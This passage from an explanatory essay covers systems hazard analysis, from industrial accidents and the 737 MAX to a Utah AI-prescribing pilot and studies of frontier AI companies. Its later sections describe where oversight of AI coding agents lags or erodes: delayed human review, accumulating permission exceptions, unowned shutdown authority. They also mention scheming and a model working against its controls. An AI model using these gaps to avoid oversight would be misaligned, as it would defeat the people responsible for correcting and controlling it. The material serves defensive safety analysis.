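The Moerdijk loop had other loops above it. Managers counted on operators to notice anything odd and stop the process, but did not train them to start up the plant. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion, and knowing about those incidents did not prevent the one at Moerdijk. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right written procedures and did a few spot checks on whether staff used them.

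The Boeing 737 MAX is a better-known example. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. After the crashes, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

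In STAMP's terms, the regulators' process model of the software was based on a different aircraft, and the pilots' model lacked the differences that mattered. A diagram of only the aircraft and its crew would show that the pilots did not understand the software, but not why, or who could have told them. The manufacturer controlled what both the regulators and the pilots knew, so an analysis without the manufacturer's managers leaves out the common source of both errors.

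Money and staffing also contributed to the loss of the Mars lander. JPL had asked for the lander to be built for about half the cost of an earlier Mars mission and supervised the work with a team of about ten. Many of the contractor's staff worked 60-hour weeks. The board concluded that these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups, which is how the people writing the code could be left unaware of a known sensor fault.

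In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson requires only that someone suitable hold each safety responsibility. She does not conclude that safety always requires government regulation, and she prefers that companies take on these responsibilities themselves because they directly control design and operation.

Control structures can also decay when one part changes and the others do not. Leveson, following Leplat, calls this asynchronous evolution. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from the Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's navigation software, and was lost shortly after launch. The coding agent has a similar mismatch when it runs a new model with last year's permissions.

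### What the older methods can still do

Engineers who use fault trees can point out that one identified the Mars lander's problem before the landing. JPL had more than 50 senior experts build a fault tree for the descent, and the tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The contractor then described how it had designed and tested its software, and the experts were satisfied. After the loss, another fault tree led investigators to a separate error in the lander's radio software. The board advised future missions to draw up such trees before planning their tests.

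This weakens any claim that only a systems method could have found the fault. It also supports Leveson's emphasis on feedback, because the experts asked the right question but got a false answer. Someone needed to rerun the test, and a better diagram would not necessarily have helped.

Leveson now presents STAMP as an extension of the older approach. Parts still break, and engineers have to prevent those failures or limit the damage. Leveson and Thomas treat the chain of failures as a special case within STAMP, so an analyst who uses STAMP well should find everything a fault tree would have found.

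Accident models besides STAMP also include organisations. The psychologist James Reason's 1990 "Swiss cheese" model represents a system's defences as slices of cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In a common version, the slices are organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions in which people work, and their unsafe acts. Reason developed the model with a nuclear engineer, John Wreathall. *From theory to practice*, a history of their collaboration, describes the model as a reference model for organisational accidents in transport, energy and healthcare.

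Leveson regards the Swiss cheese model as another version of the domino model. In *An STPA Primer*, Leveson objects that it treats the holes as lining up at random, which would require the slices to be independent. A second objection is that the order of the slices implies that organisational influences lead to unsafe supervision, which leads to unsafe acts. These objections are in tension, because if bad management causes bad supervision, the slices are not independent, and a reader can take the picture as a warning about that dependence.

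A more telling criticism is that the picture is static. Safeguard's *Pure reason* notes that Reason once added a mouse nibbling at a slice to suggest that defences wear away, but says the model still could not represent how this happens. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews the criticisms and concludes that the model remains relevant because of its systemic foundations and its long use in high-risk industries. It also encourages researchers to keep looking for alternatives.

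### What STAMP adds, and what remains in dispute

A Swiss cheese diagram of Moerdijk could have slices for management, operators and safety devices, each with a hole. An analyst using the control structure also examines what each controller believed, where that belief came from, and what information could have corrected it. This can lead to specific measures, such as checking the assumptions behind a safety analysis while the plant is running. Leveson suggests that Shell could have monitored the catalyst for changes, since the original safety analysis depended on the catalyst not reacting.

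Analysts may find more hazards this way, but there is less evidence for it than the early claims suggest. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas wrote that STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, had found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison. In a 2026 paper, Leveson was more careful about one of those methods, HAZOP, in which a team looks for deviations from a plant's intended operation. She wrote that very few scientific comparisons exist, that many used simple examples, and that STPA teams often lacked experience.

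The best comparison, in Leveson's view, comes from a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but missed a flaw in the automatic shutdown that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, identified the fire's causes and the necessary corrections without knowing about the fire. This is encouraging, but it is only one incident at one plant, and a method's success may depend a good deal on the people using it.

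Safety scientists who prefer probabilities have another reason to hesitate over STAMP, which defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints and so gives no figure that a regulator can compare with a limit. Leveson thinks attempts to calculate such figures for software and management have been disappointing and may never succeed. But the figures remain useful for pumps and valves with long failure records, so a plant with both software and pumps will probably need both kinds of analysis.

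Systems thinkers also disagree among themselves. In *Safety-III*, Leveson disputes Erik Hollnagel's resonance model, in which ordinary variations in how people and machines perform can combine to cause an accident.

Analyzing a control structure can also turn up more causes than anyone can easily rank. In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, investigators identified 130 factors. One officer faced a court martial and was acquitted. Leveson sees the long list of factors as a strength, because the more people learn about an accident, the harder it becomes to blame one person and the easier it becomes to find ways to prevent another. But a manager with money for five repairs would still have to choose which of the 130 factors to address.

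## How is a systems hazard analysis of an AI deployment done?

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the ideas behind STAMP before an accident happens. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify which of its commands could create a hazard, and work out how that could happen. Later steps often reveal hazards that the first one missed, so analysts expect to revise the list.

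A small medical service in Utah is a convenient example because the state has published a good deal about how it supervises the service. The hazards an analyst finds in a hazard analysis are possibilities, not evidence that the service has harmed anyone.

### The Utah acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of Nolla Derm, an app that assesses acne and prescribes medicine for it. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, so the company needed an exemption. The terms are in *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made by that Utah office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and states that the exemption is not an endorsement.

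Patients verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026). The app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if it determines that one is appropriate. Patients then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a company clinician, according to the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

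According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may prescribe only low-risk medicines that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Automatic rules called hard stops block patients or pass them to a physician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if they have severe acne or a known contraindication (a medical reason not to use the treatment).

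Physicians check the app's work less and less as the pilot goes on:

- In stage 1, two Utah-licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
- In stage 2, the app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- In stage 3, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% of cases, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

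Lund reports that stage 1 covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, while stage 2 covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight. To advance, the service must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The state also requires that the app miss no hard stops, and it refers to "hundreds of cases" rather than the company's figure of 100 patients. Fadul told KSL that stage 2 would cover roughly the next 500 patients, for about 600 in all. The calculations below use 100 and 500.

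All of this comes from the state, the company or press reports. The losses and hazards in the analysis, and the links marked "assumed" in the control structure, are assumptions made for the exercise. An analyst working for the state would check them against the company's safety protocol, which is part of the agreement.

### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system and asking what each of them values. Patients value their health and privacy. The state wants evidence, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives learning whether to update a rule as the main reason for these agreements. A pilot that gave a misleadingly good result would therefore be a loss to the state even if nobody came to harm. An analyst might start with these losses:

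- L-1: A patient suffers serious harm.
- L-2: Outsiders obtain private health information.
- L-3: Utah changes its prescribing rules because of misleading evidence.

The analyst then links each hazard to the losses it could lead to. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because it leaves unclear what is wrong.

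- H-1: A patient has a prescription for a medicine that they should not use. [L-1]
- H-2: A patient who needs a physician remains in automated care. [L-1]
- H-3: The service prescribes with less review than the evidence about its errors supports. [L-1, L-3]
- H-4: People without permission can read patients' records. [L-2]

"The AI misreads a photograph" is not on the list, because it is only a possible cause of H-1 or H-2.

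Analysts derive safety constraints by restating each hazard as a requirement to prevent it. H-3 becomes the requirement that review must never fall below the level that the evidence supports. Other constraints cover what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if a patient has the wrong medicine, someone must find out and reach them before serious harm results. Neither constraint specifies how to meet it. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early, since analysts may then overlook a better one. Approval by two physicians is one way to meet the first constraint, and admitting patients more slowly might be another.

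The rest of the example leaves privacy aside and follows the first three hazards.

### Step two: the control structure

The control structure has the state at the top and the patient at the bottom. The state's AI office and licensing division appear together because both must agree to the pilot.

| Who controls what | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| The state controls the company | Approves each move to lighter review; can end the pilot at any time | Monthly and quarterly reports; notice of severe events within 24 hours; outside audits of decision records |
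| The company controls the AI | Builds in the permitted medicines and hard stops; pauses direct prescribing; updates the model (assumed) | Records of decisions, hard stops and complaints |
| The company controls the physicians' work | Assigns cases and sets the pace of review (assumed) | How often physicians agree with the AI |
| Physicians control the AI's prescriptions | Approve or reject them in stage 1; order corrections later (assumed) | The AI's proposal, with the patient's photos and answers (assumed) |
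| The AI controls the patient's treatment | Prescribes, refuses, or passes the case to a physician | Photos, questionnaire and weekly check-ins |
| The pharmacy controls the supply of medicine | Dispenses the medicine or holds it back (assumed) | The prescription, and the patient's other medicines on file (assumed) |

Patients also have some control, because they can stop using the medicine or ask to speak to a physician at any hour at no extra cost.

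Drawing the links shows where different controllers depend on the same information. If the two physicians see only the photos and answers that the app received, neither can know about a pregnancy the patient did not mention. The second physician helps catch errors of judgement but does little to fill in missing information.

The hard stop for severe acne may have a similar weakness. It applies to patients who score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, which usually runs from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the app itself generates an "acne severity score". If the hard stop relies on that score, it will not trigger when the app underrates a severe case. A list that counted the AI and the hard stop as two protections would not show this dependence.

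Most of the state's information about the AI also passes through the company. The exceptions come from outside auditors, who examine decision records with patients' identities removed and test the limits on the app, and from complaints that patients or physicians send directly to the state. An analyst would want to know when the first audit happens, because the state may have to approve stage 2 after only four weeks.

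### Step three: unsafe control actions

A command can create a hazard in four ways:

1. A controller gives it when it should not.
2. A controller withholds it when someone needs it.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The last type applies only to commands that continue for a time, such as a course of treatment or a period of full review.

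Most commands are unsafe only in certain circumstances. Issuing prescriptions is the purpose of the service, so the analyst can't judge whether "the AI issues a prescription" is unsafe without a context. The contexts in the table are all assumed.

| Controller and command | Type | When it creates a hazard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI issues a prescription | Given | The patient is pregnant and has not said so | H-1 |
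| The AI passes a case to a physician | Withheld | The rash is not acne, but the app classes it as mild acne | H-2 |
| The AI tells the patient to continue treatment | Goes on too long | The app takes an allergic reaction for the irritation that tretinoin often causes at first | H-1, H-2 |
| A physician rejects a prescription | Withheld | The physician is hurrying and overlooks a warning in the patient's answers | H-1 |
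| The pharmacy dispenses the medicine | Given | The pharmacist assumes that a physician has already checked the case | H-1 |
| The company installs a new version of the model | Given | The agreement figures that justified lighter review came from the old version | H-3 |
| The state approves lighter review | Too early | Physicians have reviewed too few cases for rare, dangerous errors to show up | H-3 |
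| The company keeps every case under prior review after a severe event | Stops too soon | Nobody has yet found out what caused the event | H-3 |

Only three of the eight commands come from the AI. The pharmacist's mistake is possible because every prescription in the pilot carries a physician's name and licence, even when no physician has seen the case. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) raised a related issue about an earlier Utah pilot, which it said required pharmacists to recognise automated prescriptions.

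Each row also suggests a requirement or a question. Under the agreement, the company's protocol can change only with written approval signed by all parties. So the row about the new model raises a question for the state: does a routine model update count as a change to the protocol?

### Step four: how the state could loosen review too soon

In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could happen. Leveson and Thomas distinguish scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command from those in which a safe command fails to take effect. The state's approval of lighter review can illustrate the first kind.

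Suppose that the app makes a dangerous error in one case in 500, and that reviewers catch every dangerous error they see. The chance that any one case is free of such an error is 499/500, or 0.998. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no dangerous error in *n* cases is 0.998 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- After 100 cases: 0.998^100 ≈ 0.82, or 82%.
- After 500 cases: 0.998^500 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

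So about four times in five, the physicians would finish stage 1 without seeing the problem and would report that they had found no dangerous errors. If ordinary agreement was also above 95%, the company would meet its targets and the state would have good grounds to approve stage 2. In STAMP's terms, the state's process model of the AI would be wrong even though every report it received was accurate.

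The end of stage 2 is a better check, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that reviewers would have found no dangerous error by then. That chance falls to 30% if stage 2 ends at 600 patients. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous errors, it rises to 61% after 500 cases. The service might also advance after physicians had seen an error, if the error hurt nobody, involved no hard stop, and counted as one disagreement within the 5% that the target allows.

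In stage 3, physicians would miss most of the errors. If the service grew to 1,000 patients a month, it would issue about two dangerous prescriptions a month, and physicians would sample 100 cases. The chance that the sample contained neither kind of evidence of trouble would be about 82%, as in stage 1. Physicians would also review any case in which a patient reported a side effect, so they would probably learn of harm that patients noticed, but they might miss harm that patients didn't notice or didn't connect with the medicine.

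The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The last column assumes that 10,000 more patients use the service after review becomes lighter.

| Dangerous errors | Chance of seeing none in 100 cases | Chance of seeing none in 500 cases | Expected errors among 10,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Less than 0.01% | 200 |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% | 20 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 98% | 90% | 2 |

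The rule for loosening review works well if the app makes dangerous errors often, because physicians would almost certainly notice them by the end of stage 2. It works less well if the error rate is one in 500, because physicians could miss errors that rare, and about 20 later patients would be affected. The hazard depends on both the rule and the error rate. Even at this error rate, no dangerous prescription would reach a patient if reviewers who catch every error always had to approve prescriptions. If the error rate were much lower, lighter review under the same rule might be reasonable.

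Utah has a strong safeguard that takes effect after an error does harm. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and once it does, direct prescribing pauses immediately and full physician review resumes. This limits how long the hazard can last, but only after someone has suffered the harm and connected it with the prescription.

The state could improve the decision itself by waiting for more cases, although it would need about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of this kind. It could also count Nolla's cases separately by medicine or by type of patient. It made a similar change in the earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed the rule to 250 within each group of medicines, so a long run of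 easy renewals in one group no longer counts towards another.

A third option is to plant invented patients with known contraindications among the real ones, so that reviewers don't have to wait for rare cases. The state already does something similar before a pilot starts. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants for a demonstration version that officials can try to break.

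### Step four: how a correction could fail to reach the patient

The second scenario is set in stage 2 and begins with a physician making the right decision. All of its details except the weekly review are assumptions.

A patient with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, writes "stomach problems" in the questionnaire. The hard stop searches the answers for the name of the disease and doesn't find it. The app prescribes clindamycin gel, although the US label warns against its use by people with a history of colitis. Six days later, a physician reads the patient's answers, suspects colitis and orders the treatment to stop.

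The app sends the patient a message, but the patient has turned off notifications. The pharmacy has already dispensed one tube and has a refill on file, which nobody tells the pharmacist to cancel. The company's records show the case as corrected. Its next monthly report to the state counts one disagreement between the AI and a physician, which the physician resolved. The physician believes the patient has stopped using the gel and receives no feedback to show otherwise.

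This could not happen in stage 1, when nothing goes to a pharmacy until two physicians have approved it. In stage 2, the service also needs a working way to recall a prescription. An analyst would therefore require that a case stay open until the patient has confirmed the change and the pharmacy has cancelled the refill. Asking patients at the weekly check-in which medicines they are still using could provide the missing feedback.

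### What other methods would have recorded

An accuracy test of the model would have given a score of 99.8%, assuming one dangerous error in 500 answers and no other mistakes. That score is the same in every stage of the pilot, so it can't show by itself how much review the service needs.

The state could still learn much more about rare errors from the test than from the first 100 patients. Fadul told KSL that the company had tried the app on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If those cases resembled real patients, the app's answers would have contained about 20 dangerous errors at the assumed rate, and a careful check could have found them. The test's value depends on how closely its cases match real use, in which people take photos in poor light and leave things out of questionnaires. In STPA, the test result is part of the feedback behind the state's decision, so an analyst would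 ask who sees it and how the cases were chosen.

Agreement with physicians is a weaker measure of danger. A 95% target allows disagreement in five of every 100 cases, so a tool could meet it while making a dangerous error in one case in 500 (0.2%). In a letter about the renewal pilot, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that such a tool is safe for independent use. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board also signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

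A list of the ways each component could fail would probably include a blurred photo, a wrong diagnosis, a hard stop that doesn't trigger, a physician who overlooks a warning and a message that doesn't arrive. It would therefore cover much of the second scenario, but it would be less likely to cover the first, in which the app meets its target, the physicians judge every case correctly, the company reports honestly and the state follows its own rule. A thorough team might add "the state approves lighter review too early", since engineers can apply failure analysis to procedures as well as machines. But they would have to think of it themselves, whereas STPA leads the analyst to it with the same four questions about every command.

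STPA can't supply the error rate. The figure of one in 500 was an assumption, and only tests and reviewed cases can replace it with a measurement. The analysis does show what the state should decide before stage 3: what rate of dangerous errors it would accept, and how many cases it needs to rule out a higher one. If physicians reviewed 500 cases and found no dangerous errors, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 167. That would still allow for as many as 60 dangerous errors among 10,000 later patients.

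## What have systems analyses of AI found, and how far can they be trusted?

The hazard analysis of the Utah pilot was an exercise, but researchers have also published a few systems analyses of hospital AI, image generators and AI companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of system-safety and risk-analysis methods on the most advanced AI as "comparatively limited". Most of the analyses draw on documents and interviews rather than records of an AI in use, so they describe possible failures and seldom report actual ones.

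### Three methods for one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues produced the most detailed of these analyses in June 2026. They based their generic AI company and its coding agent on safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on Californian and EU law.

They decided against estimating probabilities. Nobody has an agreed way to break a loss of control into steps, and no catastrophic case has happened from which to take a rate. They also set aside fault trees, which start from a clear triggering event, because a company may lose control of its codebase gradually. They used three other methods:

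- In STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts check a written plan of how an organisation should work for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.
- In STPA, they look for commands that could create a hazard, as in the Utah example.
- In FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they trace how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work could combine to cause harm, even if nothing has failed.

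FRAM comes from Erik Hollnagel, whose resonance model Leveson disputes. Carlucci and colleagues treat the rival approaches as complementary.

### Controls without a named owner

STECA starts from a description of how an organisation operates. AI companies don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own from the public documents. They turned it into a table of 21 control relationships among 15 controllers: five AI monitors and reviewers, four pieces of security infrastructure, and six human roles. Each row gives the controller, what it does, what it acts on, and how it gets feedback on the result. They identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies from the table and the documents behind it.

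Companies describe their everyday barriers, such as monitoring and code review, in some detail. They disclose much less about who looks after the rules behind those barriers. Besides the power to halt a deployment, which has no named holder, Carlucci and colleagues could find no named owner for three tasks:

- keeping the agent's access rights up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
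- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Californian law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

They also found four barriers whose mechanism is named without saying who writes its rules. One is the list of commands that the agent may run without approval. An engineer might add an exception to that list for a good reason, and a reviewer might approve it on that basis. But reviewers judge one change at a time, and nobody in the published structure is responsible for assessing the combined effect of, say, 50 exceptions.

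A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues report that no named person has the matching authority to narrow a deployment. The gap looks smaller in their own table, which also lets this officer "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when making decisions about scaling. The clear gap is that no one is assigned the power to pull back a model already in use when confidence in it drops.

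Companies may have filled these gaps internally. The generic company also combines safeguards from several real ones, so it may be better protected than any of them. A company that ran the same analysis on itself would probably find different gaps.

### A stop command that arrives too late

Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler structure for the STPA, with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, which changes the company's codebase. They examined seven commands and found 22 ways that giving, withholding or mistiming a command could create a hazard.

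In one of these, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have seen the problem in time but needed an approval that came too slowly, or the warning may have sat in a queue. The command to stop would come too late even though every part of the system was doing its job.

The public documents show how this might happen. Where companies give a figure, a person reviews flagged activity about 30 minutes after the agent finishes, and some agents work for hours or a whole day. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds for an hour would have run 360 commands by the end of the session, and a reviewer would look at them half an hour later. By then, automated systems might already be using the new code. The company has a classifier that can block individual actions as they happen, but the documents describe it only for the most autonomous uses.

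*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found an organisational cause for the same kind of delay. It analysed a published scenario in which an AI company gives research work to an agent it does not fully trust. The analysis listed 18 hazards and followed four unsafe commands in depth. In one, the safety team detects a serious problem but puts off the shutdown because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. The other three involved a safeguard that nobody confirmed had worked, an unreliable human check, and a permission broader than its designers realised.

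Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make such causes easier to find. They considered how including AI in a basic control loop could weaken each part of it, and produced a table of prompts for the last step of STPA. For example, an analyst might ask whether the AI processes information much faster than the person supervising it, or whether the organisation has come to depend on it.

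Barrett and colleagues' loop has one human controller and one process that contains AI. It leaves out interactions between AI agents, and it includes managers and regulators only through their effect on the safety rules that the controller receives. Managers and regulators were central to the accidents at Moerdijk and with the 737 MAX, so the prompts are more useful for checking a single loop than for analysing a whole company. Barrett and colleagues did not compare the prompts with other methods, and they say that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

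### Four ways that safeguards could erode

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to ask whether a well-designed set of controls could get worse through normal use. They divided the work into six functions, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. Code review stood out because the reviewer has to combine the engineer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules, and the monitor's risk score. The score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the change.

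In the first of the four patterns they identified, several controls drift in the same direction. Staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent's output grows. At Anthropic, people review about thirty summaries of flagged activity a week. If the agent's work doubled and that number stayed the same, the share of the work that people see would halve. Each decision could be sensible, but all of them respond to the same pressure to get more done, so the protections weaken together.

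The second pattern is the sudden mismatch described earlier, in which a company installs a new model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one.

In the third, the agent's own work gradually becomes the standard by which people judge it. The agent adds code, tests and documentation to the codebase, then reads them as context for its next task. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch that bias may come to share it.

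In the fourth pattern, a reviewer who sees the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

All four patterns are plausible, but nobody has shown that they occur at a real AI company. FRAM works best when analysts observe how people actually do their jobs, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They did reject two patterns they had drafted, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their work, so it is poorly suited to a model that deliberately works against its controls.

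A company could look for this kind of drift in its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the volume of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures would help an attacker.

### When the user is part of the hazard

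An earlier project, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), applied STPA to three cases of AI outside the large AI companies: an algorithm in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system in Canada that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

Rismani carried out all three analyses, but with different amounts of information. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. The analysis of the image generators drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper.

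The sepsis case is the clearest example of a hazard that a test of the model would miss. An audit might find the algorithm acceptably accurate and fair, and a baby could still come to harm because a doctor trusted an alarm too much or misunderstood it. The hazard also depends on the hospital's rules. Doctors control how the alarm is used if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the alarm constrains them and moves above them in the control structure, although the model has not changed.

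Rismani and colleagues found that they could keep the four steps of STPA but had to interpret them more broadly. For the image generators, they included reduced creativity and diversity among the losses. This lets an analyst consider harms that aircraft engineers rarely face, but people are less likely to agree on whether creativity has been lost than on whether an aircraft has crashed.

They also added a cause they considered specific to AI: a model's abilities or uses may change faster than the safeguards around it. Leveson's example of the Ariane 5, which reused navigation software from an older rocket, suggests that the underlying problem is older than AI. AI makes such changes faster, since a company can update a model without visibly changing anything else.

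### A safety case with no model of the system

In April 2026, outside reviewers reached a related conclusion about Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the review, which six people carried out over three months, each working about one day a week. They used Assurance 2.0 rather than STPA to examine whether the claims, arguments and evidence supported one another.

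According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the published case did not describe the whole system that DeepMind was vouching for. The reviewers needed such a description, so they built their own, with 11 components, including the people who assign and approve work, the scaffold, the memory, the tools and the monitors. According to the paper, DeepMind's tests examined only one of the 11, the language model.

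The company argued in part that the model did not understand its own situation well enough to scheme effectively. But in use, a scaffold might supply some of that understanding through instructions, stored notes and search results. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities once deployed.

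They also questioned the premise that severe harm would require great skill at avoiding notice. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This happened without anyone hiding anything, because the update had access to many machines and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the case by standards appropriate to a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. They also had little contact with the company, which may have had an unpublished system description.

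### Do these methods find what model tests miss?

Carlucci and colleagues write that all three of their methods produced findings that an analysis of the model alone would not have. This is true, but it is a weak test of the methods, because no analysis of a neural network could reveal who has the authority to switch it off. A harder test would be to compare their findings with those of a good security auditor or an experienced engineer who had the same documents and the same amount of time, but no special method.

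None of the AI studies described here included that test. Carlucci and colleagues had no comparison group. Mylius compared STPA with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Rismani and colleagues did compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on image generators. They concluded that STPA was more structured and took better account of hazards that come from how a company organises its work. This is useful evidence, but the same researchers then built their guidelines on STPA, the method they preferred.

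The external review included a small, unplanned test of its structured method. Before starting the structured work, each reviewer read the safety case and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the concerns that the review later developed. When the reviewers reread the notes at the end, they found several significant points that the structured work had not pursued, such as whether the case should have considered the model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability.

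The structured work seems to have done more to explain and support the concerns than to discover them. The comparison is rough because the reviewers had studied the method the week before their first reading. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance also noticed more problems, so who does the analysis may matter as much as which method they use.

The most encouraging practical evidence comes from outside AI safety. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which only two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a real service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. But the cause of an incident is easier to recognise after it has happened, and Mylius mentions no second team that looked for the same defects by another method.

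The comparison at the fertiliser plant was better designed in this respect, because the STPA team did not know about the fire whose causes it identified. AI companies could run a similar comparison. Mylius proposes that one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, track the cost, and compare their results with the hazards the company's existing process has found. The company could also withhold some past incidents from the team and check whether the analysis predicted them.

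### Would another team find the same hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would produce different control structures and lists of hazards from the same documents. In their own study, the hazards they could find depended on which controllers they included. The STECA table has 15 controllers, including a senior safety officer. The STPA diagram has three, none of them executives, so the analysts could not have used it to find an unsafe command by an executive. Both choices were reasonable for their purpose, but a team with only the STPA diagram would have missed the problem of who can narrow a deployment.

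Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, also list subjectivity as a known weakness of STPA that can make results inconsistent or biased. They used ChatGPT to help analyse a car's emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, then compared the results with published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT was unreliable by itself, but experts who worked back and forth with it could sometimes do better than experts alone. Although the version they used is long out of date, the result suggests that a competent team's first list can leave out hazards that a second contributor would add.

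In reply to this criticism, Carlucci and colleagues say that the methods make judgement auditable and do not try to remove it. For example, their table of unsafe commands has a column for commands that stop too soon or last too long, which is empty for all seven commands. A reader might ask whether it should include a temporary permission that outlasts its task. The analysts could answer that they had already covered this under a failure to reduce excess permissions. This exchange would be much harder if they had offered only an expert opinion.

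An audit lets readers challenge what the analysts put in the diagram, but readers who share the analysts' assumptions may miss what the analysts missed. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and then comparing their lists.

Such a comparison could also give a rough estimate of how many hazards every team missed. Suppose one team found 40 hazards, another found 30, and 20 were on both lists. The second team then found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all the hazards, the total would be about 60, and the two teams, which found 50 between them, would have missed about 10. The true total would probably be higher if both teams had similar training, because they would tend to miss the same hazards.

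The similarities between the published studies are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the same people contributed to several of them. Sean Fillingham co-wrote the external review and the papers by Barrett and colleagues and Carlucci and colleagues, and Mylius is credited with advice or comments in both of those papers. Several of the studies point to slow human oversight. That finding may be right, but the studies are not independent sources for it.

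### Long lists with no order of priority

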